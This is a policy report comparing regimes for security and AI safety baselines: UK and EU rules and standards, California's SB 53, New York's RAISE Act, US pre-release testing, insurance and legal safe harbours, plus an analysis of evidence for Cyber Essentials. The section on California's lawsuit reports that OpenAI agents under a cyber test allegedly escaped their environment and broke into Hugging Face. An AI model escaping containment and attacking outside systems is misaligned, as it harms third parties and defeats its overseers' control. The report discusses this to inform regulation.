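Half of those who answered a question about gaps in the draft wanted something added, often on ethics, bias or safety. DSIT ruled these topics out of scope because the code dealt only with security. On safety, it pointed to existing law on harmful content and to a promised new law on the most powerful models.

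### The promised law on powerful models

The government had announced that law in the King's Speech of July 2024. The law would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI and give AISI a basis in statute. DSIT repeated the promise in January 2025.

Nearly two years later, the law still does not exist. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI (the most capable models). The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to see a model before release, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

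Ministers have relied on negotiation instead. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told parliament in October that the government had been working with developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI to unreleased models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). AISI was then testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's access is not very secure, because the government has to negotiate to keep it.

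The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, used the same insecurity to argue against legislating. In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, he rejected a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release because Britain might then lose access to the models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

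The device law supports Byrne's argument, since it reached foreign manufacturers through importers and shops. But if one maker of video doorbells stops selling in Britain, shops can sell plenty of others. Very few companies make the most capable AI models, and none of them is British, so losing even one would matter.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures only weakly support Smith's argument against regulation. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, perhaps data protection rules or commercial choice. The EU's rate was only four percentage points higher, despite its AI Act and several other digital laws. However, enforcement was fairly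 light, and developers might react more strongly to a government that could block a release.

Despite this caution, the government has moved towards limited powers in another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would come later.

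Smith reads the clause much more broadly. If an energy company builds on an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. She also makes the fair complaint that ministers introduced such a power at the last stage for substantive amendments.

The clause would cover a developer through its customers but leave the requirements to later regulations, so Britain may have a legal power over AI developers before it has decided what to require of them. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

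### How the EU's AI Act depends on standards

The European Union legislated on AI without waiting to see whether a voluntary code worked. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses. These include ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit, marking exams, and serving as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

The Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and logs, allow human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. These requirements cover both AI safety and AI security. They don't specify how accurate the software must be or how to measure its accuracy.

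European product law usually fills this gap with harmonised standards, in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the technical detail.
2. Committees of experts draft a standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

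The presumption is valuable because it changes what the company has to prove. A company may comply by means other than the standard, but it must then persuade a regulator that its own method is good enough. An authority can still challenge a company that follows the standard, but has to show what is wrong.

For most high-risk uses, the company does its own conformity assessment. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor unless the company has applied the harmonised standards in full. If there are no such standards, the company must use an outside assessor.

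The standards supporting the EU AI Act are late. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed it, partly because they work by consensus among experts from many countries and companies. The subject is also harder than most, because there was no agreed way to measure, for example, whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly, whereas a standard for lifts can draw on a century of engineering. International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 were of limited help because they address risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to the people its systems affect.

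ETSI finished its standard in months because the British government had already written the text. But the standard has no formal role under the AI Act, so following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU changed the timetable in 2026.

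| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2027 | August 2028 |

There was a good case for the delay, because without standards thousands of companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and careful small firms would probably have spent the most on lawyers. But the legislators had made their law depend on private bodies whose pace they couldn't control, as the US defence department had done with its assessors. In both cases, companies that had put off preparing ended up better off than those that had prepared.

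### Europe's code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. All developers of these models must document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

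These duties began in August 2025 with no harmonised standards to support them. As a substitute, the Commission uses a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants and published in July 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists, a company can demonstrate compliance by following the code, but it does not get the full presumption of conformity.

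The chapter on safety and security leaves a lot to the developer. A signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which levels it would accept. It tests each model against that framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. The code also calls for outside evaluators to examine the model in most cases. Its rules on reporting incidents are stricter, with deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

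Most of the leading American developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as did Mistral, the main French developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the law, but it had to find another way to show that it did.

Signing is not evidence that a company complies. The AI Office could not fine these companies until August 2026, so it has had only a few months to act on what it receives. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, demand access to a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one.

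### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much shorter. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

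A large developer must publish a safety framework, and then follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

- decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- reduces those risks, and uses outside evaluators to check them;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
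- identifies and responds to serious incidents.

The law requires companies to address these topics but lets them choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law prohibits lying about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

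Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The narrow definition of an incident leaves a serious security gap. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so if a spy stole a model, the developer might have nothing to report until somebody got hurt.

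New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up close to California's law after she negotiated changes. Both laws use the same thresholds for large developers and require them to publish a framework. New York's act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates a dedicated office inside the state's financial regulator.

| Law | Who sets the detailed measures | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
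|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Standards bodies | 15 days, sooner for the worst | €15 million or 3% of revenue |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer, within the code's process | 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of revenue |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

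The state penalties are small for companies of this size. At its February 2026 revenue rate of $14 billion a year, Anthropic took in $1 million in under 40 minutes. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would have been $420 million. State fines for repeated violations could add up, and a public finding that a developer had lied about safety would probably harm it more than the fine, but neither state can rely on fines alone.

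New York began setting up enforcement before the RAISE Act's duties took effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office made the hire in September 2026. Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that large developers must register with the oversight office by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (Compliance Week, 2026) describes the unit's remit as protecting residents' safety and privacy from AI harms, which could cover much more than the RAISE Act.

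Registration is a modest but useful step. It will give New York a list of names and contacts, whereas DSIT's researchers had to find device manufacturers themselves, and few replied.

California has more experience with such a law. The best-known complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute concerned what OpenAI had promised rather than how dangerous the model was.

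A bigger case followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This accusation is broader than failing to follow a published document, and if the state wins on it, the case could do more to set a minimum level of protection than the framework duty has done.

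Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because California's emergency office isn't due to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The federal government may stop AI baselines from spreading through state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Federal testing before release

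The federal government has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

That same month the government limited access to AI models without one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

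*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the law and national security site Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The argument is persuasive, because a developer that has watched the government pull a competitor's best products for nearly three weeks will not treat a request for early access as optional. But a licensing system normally bars anyone from selling without approval, and the order does not. A smaller developer that the government hasn't noticed can presumably still release what it likes.

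The arrangement's advantages are that officials can test the model itself instead of reading the company's account of it, and can act in days. Commerce did in June what the British committee wants the British government to be able to do.

Its weakness is that nobody outside the government knows the standard. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant must show, how long the decision takes and where to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers therefore cannot prepare for the test, and the public cannot tell whether the government stopped a model because it was dangerous or because officials disliked the company. The defence department's unlawful retaliation against Anthropic makes the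 second explanation plausible.

Secrecy also stops the arrangement from spreading, because other governments cannot copy an unpublished standard. Australia could copy Britain's device rules because they were published. The arrangement may still affect other countries directly, since AISI's access to American models depends partly on the US government's cooperation.

### Who should write the measure

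Apart from Washington's arrangement, these laws take two approaches. The British device law specifies the measures companies must take, and the EU is trying to do the same for high-risk AI through standards. SB 53, the RAISE Act and most of the EU's code for general-purpose models require a process and let each company write its own measures.

When the law sets a specific measure, a company cannot lower it when a competitor is about to release something better. A regulator can also prove a breach without arguing about what the company meant, so a device maker cannot defend a shared default password by pointing to its own framework.

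A law can only require the right measure if somebody knows what it is, and for much of AI safety nobody does yet. That's one reason the European standards are late. SB 53 took effect three months after it was signed, while the AI Act's main high-risk duties will start more than three years after the Act became law. The measures may also be out of date by the time they arrive, as AISI's hardest tests soon were.

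When companies write their own measures, the people who know the models best do the work, and the framework can change as the models do. Vague promises also become statements that a prosecutor can use. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a consumer protection claim, but it now risks a penalty under a law written for such cases.

Holding developers to their own promises gives them an incentive to make vague ones. If one developer promises not to release a model if specialists can bypass its safeguards within twenty hours, and another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations", the first has made the better promise but is the only one likely to be caught breaking it. A company can also withdraw a demanding promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate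 safeguards in place beforehand. Anthropic did so openly and gave its reasons, which is all that California's law requires for such a change.

Early compliance with the publishing duty looks good, since the leading developers all have frameworks, but this is weak evidence of the law's effect. Sixteen AI companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, so the law mostly made an existing commitment mandatory for large developers.

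Outsiders have more trouble checking whether developers follow their frameworks. They can read a framework but not the developer's internal test results or the access logs for its model weights. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Legislators could partly close this gap, without agreeing on a single standard, by requiring an independent evaluator to report whether each developer did what its framework promised. Developers could still promise little without penalty, but those that made stronger commitments would be more credible.

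## Insurers, large customers and liability rules

Most firms have no government contract and fall under none of these laws. Customers, insurers and the risk of being sued can each still make a baseline worth adopting. In Britain, customers have had much more effect than insurers.

### Customers who ask for the certificate

DSIT's evaluation asked organisations for the single main reason they had first obtained Cyber Essentials.

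| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| A contract required it | 35% |
| To reassure customers about security | 19% |
| A customer required it | 17% |
| To improve security | 16% |
| To attract new customers | 6% |
| To get the free insurance | Under 1% |

DSIT assumes that firms citing a contract requirement meant government contracts. But the survey option didn't specify the type of buyer, so some of those firms may have been satisfying a private one. A third of recent contracts required certification, and some of those were also with private buyers.

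Firms are less demanding as buyers. Only 15% of certified organisations require the certificate from their own suppliers and plan to continue, while 33% are considering it and 51% are not. However, 61% say they are more likely to choose a certified supplier, as do 23% of organisations that have never held the certificate. Stating this preference in a survey doesn't commit them to anything, and it may have little effect when the uncertified supplier is cheaper. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook*, which advises large companies on spreading the scheme, warns that promoting it to a few suppliers has limited impact and that a company wanting significant improvement needs to require it.

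Buyers save time when their suppliers are certified. Certified organisations estimated that they spent 264 minutes checking the security of each uncertified supplier, and 58 minutes less if the supplier had a basic certificate. At that rate, a company with 500 suppliers would save about 480 hours if all of them were certified. Suppliers benefit less. One large business told the evaluators that being certified had never allowed it to skip the rest of a customer's questionnaire.

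This pressure mostly runs from large buyers to smaller suppliers. People interviewed for the evaluation thought small firms might hesitate to question a much bigger supplier's security, or doubt that the supplier would take them seriously.

### Banks, ministers and a pledge

In October 2024 six banks and building societies (Barclays, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and TSB) agreed to give Cyber Essentials a larger role in how they manage suppliers. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Commitment* (2024) describes the aim as promoting the scheme and incorporating it in supplier requirements, but sets no date or number of suppliers. The same day, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, spoke more cautiously of "exploring ways" to expand the scheme's role.

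A year later, in *Making cyber security a board responsibility* (2025), UK ministers asked the heads of leading companies to require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains, noting that only 14% of British businesses assessed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. In July 2026 the request became a public pledge. Signatories of DCMS's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join a free NCSC warning service, and audit how many of their suppliers hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. They also promise a "risk-based approach" to requiring the certificate, so each company decides which suppliers must have it.

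The government doesn't formally check whether signatories keep these promises, but it can see whether a company has registered for the warning service and the tool that looks up suppliers' certificates. DSIT's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) also says that signatories don't have to be certified themselves.

The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* counted fewer than 15 of the 350 largest listed companies among the pledge's 70 founding signatories. Another 20 were major government suppliers, which had been invited separately. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, thought most big companies already met an equivalent standard and had little reason to adopt this one. That explains why they might not certify themselves, but the pledge also asks them to require certification of their suppliers, many of which have no equivalent. MacColl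 also saw a familiar British pattern in which a weak response to a voluntary scheme gives ministers a case for regulation.

The list has since grown to more than 230, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The same announcement included a 75% cut in the price of basic certification for small and medium-sized firms, to between £80 and £125 plus VAT, and free certification for groups of suppliers that signatories refer. The discount saves a firm at most £375, a small part of the £4,941 that organisations had reported spending on average to get certified, although the smallest firms presumably spend much less.

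So far the push has not visibly accelerated the scheme. Certificates rose by 19% in the year to March 2025, before the letter, and by 20% in the following year. DCMS (2026) reports 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, 4% more than in the year to March, which is roughly in line with the earlier trend. It is too early to judge the pledge, because many buyers will add the requirement only when a contract is renewed.

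### What insurers can reward

Some insurers backed Cyber Essentials when it launched and offered incentives to certified firms. The most visible incentive today is a free insurance policy for smaller organisations. IASME's *Access to incident response included with Cyber Essentials* (2025) lists £25,000 of cover for those that certify the whole organisation and opt in. The policy includes a 24-hour incident helpline.

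The government puts the average cost of a significant attack on a British business at about £195,000, roughly eight times the policy's limit. That average includes larger firms, and the helpline may be worth more to a small firm than the money. In DSIT's survey, 55% of certified organisations had qualified for the insurance and taken it, and they rated its value at 6.6 out of 10. Hardly any had certified in order to get it.

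Ordinary cyber insurance influences security through the application form, where insurers ask whether the company uses multi-factor authentication, keeps backups separate from its main network and installs updates promptly. Insurers became much stricter after a run of expensive ransomware claims around 2020 and 2021, and many refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication.

The form is a self-assessment, and the insurer may check the answers only after a claim. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had said it protected its servers with multi-factor authentication but used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. The threat of losing cover gives firms a reason to answer carefully, but a firm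 that misunderstood a question may not find out until it makes a claim.

Companies often need a control in place to buy cover, but its effect on price is less exact. To justify a discount, an insurer needs to know how much the control reduces claims. Suppose 2% of small firms make a claim each year and a control cuts that to 1.5%. To detect the difference reliably in one year, the insurer would need records for about 11,000 firms with the control and 11,000 without it. Few insurers have that many comparable customers, and attackers may have changed their methods by the time the figures are ready.

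Firms that adopt one control tend to adopt others, which makes it hard to tell how much any one of them helps. The insurer behind the British scheme's free policy can compare claims from certified and uncertified firms, but that comparison cannot show which of the five controls matters most, because every certified firm is supposed to have all five.

Insurers also compete with each other. Cyber insurance prices have fallen since their peak, and an insurer that insists on strict security requirements when cover is plentiful may lose the customer to one that doesn't. In the British survey, requirements from insurers appeared only among the "other" reasons for certifying, which together accounted for 3% of answers.

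### Safe harbours after a breach

When a company loses customers' data, those customers may sue it for failing to take reasonable care. The law in most places doesn't list what reasonable care includes, so each side hires experts to argue about it.

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a company a legal defence if it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include SP 800-171, the broader SP 800-53 catalogue and the ISO 27000 family of standards. The programme may vary with the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

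The company has to prove the defence. Suppose thieves take 20,000 customer records from a furniture retailer in Columbus, and the customers sue for negligence. The retailer would produce its written programme, explain which framework it followed, and use its logs and risk assessments to show that it was following the programme at the time of the theft. If the court agreed, the negligence claim would fail, but a claim for breach of contract could still go ahead. The Act doesn't penalise companies without such a programme, and it expressly avoids setting a minimum standard.

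Other states have adopted variations. In Connecticut, following a framework protects companies only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award as punishment. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with requirements that depend on size. Those with fewer than 20 employees need only simple measures such as password policies and staff training, which are closer to Cyber Essentials than to SP 800-171.

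There is no good evidence that these laws have raised uptake. They don't require companies to register their security programmes, so nobody has counts from before and after the laws passed. The incentive is probably weak. Many data breach suits settle, or fail because the customers cannot show they suffered any loss, so a defence that applies at trial may never be used. A company must also pay for the programme now to reduce the cost of a lawsuit that may never come. The defence is likely to matter most to companies that already follow a framework and only need to document it better.

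### Credit for following an AI framework

Texas has applied the same idea to AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to, for example, discriminate unlawfully or encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation itself in certain ways, such as by testing its system, including trying to break it. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with a similar recognised framework.

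This gives NIST's voluntary framework some legal value, but not much. The Act mostly punishes deliberate conduct, so a company that makes an honest mistake may not need a defence. A company can also qualify for the defence through testing, without following any framework. And as is usual with process requirements, a company can follow NIST's framework and still accept a serious risk.

Colorado wrote a similar defence into its 2024 law on high-risk AI, naming both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. Legislators delayed the law before it took effect and changed it in 2026. Companies are unlikely to invest in a framework to gain a legal defence if they expect legislators to rewrite the law before they can use it.

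### Insuring AI

Insurers have so far been quicker to limit their exposure to AI than to reward safe use of it. Most older liability policies don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover claims over, for example, a chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice. In 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI.

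An exclusion removes cover from careful and careless deployers alike, so it does not reward good practice. It could still help spread a baseline if insurers sold the cover back to companies that met certain conditions, as they did with multi-factor authentication.

That cover is hard to price, partly because there are few past claims and partly because many deployers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 claims and will almost never see more than 20. If they all use one model and any fault in it affects every company at once, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case. A deployer's own controls, such as requiring human approval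 for payments, would limit the damage in both cases, and an insurer could ask about them on a form.

Some companies are selling AI insurance anyway. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that pay when an AI system performs much worse than it did in testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a private certificate for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security and safety. Certification involves testing the agent as well as reviewing the company's paperwork, which goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

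Linking certificates to insurance may also reduce private assessors' conflict of interest, because an insurer that pays the claims loses money if the test is too easy. This works only if the company that sets the test also bears a good share of the losses.

Large customers could demand certificates like these from firms that sell AI applications, much as St James's Place did with its partner businesses. A bank, for example, can insist that a small supplier of recruitment software hold one. Few customers have enough power to demand the same from developers of the underlying models, such as OpenAI and Google, which are often much bigger than the companies buying from them.

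### California's case against OpenAI

Courts can reach the developers directly. The lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of them written with AI in mind. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. It also alleges that:

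- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing and training its models;
- in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment;
- it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

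The state accuses OpenAI of working without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", but nobody has agreed which safeguards are necessary when a developer tests a model that can hack. The case is not a negligence claim, but a court would still have to compare what OpenAI did with what it should have done, and a recognised minimum would make that easier. It could require developers to run such tests on a network with no route to the internet, to have someone review alerts within an hour, and to stop the test if an agent reaches an outside system. A judge could check each of these AI safety requirements against OpenAI's records. ETSI's standard would help less because it makes log analysis optional.

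Without a minimum, the obvious comparison is with what other developers do, and OpenAI's reply suggests that comparison. American courts don't have to accept common practice as good enough. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judges reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

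A published minimum would also protect careful developers, because a developer that had met it could show in court exactly what it had done. If California wins, the judge's order would apply only to OpenAI, but it might be the first detailed list of safeguards for testing dangerous models that a court had enforced. Insurers could copy that list into their application forms.

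## Whether baselines reduce harm

Purchasing officers, insurers and others who promote a baseline assume that it reduces harm. That assumption combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the controls stop attacks in a test, that organisations with the controls suffer less harm than those without them, and that requiring the controls reduces harm across a whole population. The third claim matters most to a government and has the least evidence.

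### The 99% figure

According to DSIT's 2024 evaluation, the five Cyber Essentials controls stop up to 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. The figure comes from a government-funded Lancaster University study, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015). The team interviewed four small or medium-sized firms, in finance, specialist services, web development and hospitality, and modelled each firm's network on paper. They then picked 200 software flaws at random from a public list, half from 2013 and half from 2014, and replaced any that didn't suit the study. For each flaw, they judged, without attacking a real system, whether the controls would block an attack fully, partly or not at all.

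| Judgement | All 200 flaws | The 137 that applied to at least one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Controls block the attack | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Controls partly block it | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| Controls don't block it | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

The 99% figure counts partly blocked flaws as successes and leaves out flaws in products the four firms didn't use. DSIT wrongly applies it to all 200 flaws. In 59 of the 61 partly blocked cases, the firm was exposed until the vendor released a fix.

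A later article, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), reports on the same four firms and the same 200 flaws, but DSIT also cites it as if it were separate evidence from 20 firms. The 20 firms only answered a survey, which the researchers used to check that the four were typical.

The study acknowledges that its results depend on firms applying the controls almost perfectly. It also leaves out phishing, dishonest staff and targeted attacks. Its other main finding, that a network without the controls blocked none of the attacks, is close to true by definition. Few real firms have no protection at all, and the finance firm in the study already had a firewall.

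Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, add that real attackers use the few flaws that give the best return for their effort, rather than choosing at random, and that only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited. Woods and Seymour therefore expect the real protection to fall well below the published figure. The study behind that figure does support the claim that the five controls address most of the known flaws in an ordinary small network, provided the firm keeps up with them.

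### Forty-five real break-ins

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, obtained reports on 50 incidents from a security services company, 45 of which had enough detail to use. They drew each attack as a tree of steps and marked the points where a control could have stopped it.

At the earliest steps of each attack, the five controls alone would have been enough in 25 of the 45 cases. In 19 cases the victim also needed something outside the scheme, such as staff training or monitoring, and in one case only an outside measure would have helped. Over the whole opening phase, the five controls would have been enough in 17 cases.

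The controls also rank differently in this study. Security updates contributed most often in the Lancaster study, but were relevant to only 19 of these 45 incidents, the fewest of the five controls. Firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant to 39. The rankings probably differ because the Lancaster study started from a list of software flaws, which makes updates look essential, while many of the real incidents began with a phishing email.

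All 45 cases were successful attacks on one company's clients, so the sample excludes attacks that the controls had already stopped. The researchers also had hindsight, whereas a firm has to get the relevant setting right before an attack. A certificate doesn't guarantee this. *Mind the security gap*, a University of Strathclyde dissertation, notes serious breaches at British organisations that held Cyber Essentials certification at the time.

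### Where the 92% comes from

The most quoted evidence that certified firms suffer less is a comparison of insurance claims. The figure has changed twice:

- NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) described certified small and medium-sized firms as 60% less likely to need to claim.
- The next year's review reported 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data.
- IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) raised this to 92%, which ministers have since repeated.

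The NCSC says the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification, so the data cover only the £25,000 policy for smaller organisations.

DSIT describes the comparison group as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. It isn't obvious who these organisations are, since the policy normally comes with the certificate. They may have bought the cover separately, in which case they probably expected to need it more than firms that got it free with the certificate. Some of the certified firms may also have forgotten they were insured.

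None of these publications gives the number of policies or claims, and a few claims could change the result substantially. About 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and 55% of the users DSIT surveyed had taken the insurance, which suggests roughly 17,000 policies. If, for illustration, those 17,000 firms made 17 claims in a year and 400 uncertified policyholders made five, the claim rates would be 0.1% and 1.25%, so the certified firms' rate would be 92% lower. If only two of the 400 had claimed, it would be 80% lower, and if only one had, 60% lower.

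Claims also undercount attacks. Assured (2025) reports the government's finding that firms with cyber insurance rarely claim, even when eligible, because they worry about cost.

### How careful firms distort the comparison

Even a stable gap based on thousands of claims would not show how much the controls reduce claims, because firms choose whether to certify. In another example with invented numbers, 10,000 ordinary firms make 100 claims a year. Another 10,000 have careful owners who train their staff and query odd invoices, and would make only 16 claims even without the five controls. The careful firms all certify, and the controls halve their claims to eight.

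An insurer comparing the two groups would find 92% fewer claims among the certified firms, even though the controls prevented only half the claims those firms would otherwise have made. Other combinations would produce the same gap.

| Claims the careful firms would make without the controls, for every 100 from ordinary firms | What the controls must do to produce a 92% gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | Cut claims by 92% |
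| 40 | Cut claims by 80% |
| 16 | Cut claims by 50% |
| 8 | Nothing |

The published figure is consistent with every row. The top row is unlikely, because it would be true only if firms that volunteer for a security scheme were no more careful than other firms. The bottom row is also unlikely, because the break-in study found many attacks that the controls could have stopped. Claims data alone cannot narrow the range further.

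Other distortions can make the controls look weaker than they are. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of British businesses reported having all five controls, although under 1% held a certificate. Some of the insurer's uncertified firms therefore probably had the controls too. Firms that attract more attacks also tend to spend more on security, which can have a similar effect. *SoK*, by Woods and Böhme, shows that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can give misleading results for reasons like these.

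### A survey of confidence

DSIT's evaluation compared firms that used the scheme with firms that did not, so it did not separate the effect of the controls from the kind of firm that adopts them. Its consultants had considered questioning firms before they certified and again at least a year later, which could have separated the two. They chose the comparison because it was quicker and the scheme had already run for years.

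They surveyed 606 users (532 with a current certificate and 74 who had let theirs lapse) and 516 organisations that had never been certified. They also interviewed 33 of the users. They did not try to count successful attacks, because many firms never have one and those that do may not admit it, so the results are mostly opinions. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats.

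DSIT acknowledges that not every user had an equal chance of taking part, because Certification Bodies forwarded the survey to their own clients. It also notes that the consultants did not match the two groups in detail, and warns that users may have been more security-minded from the start.

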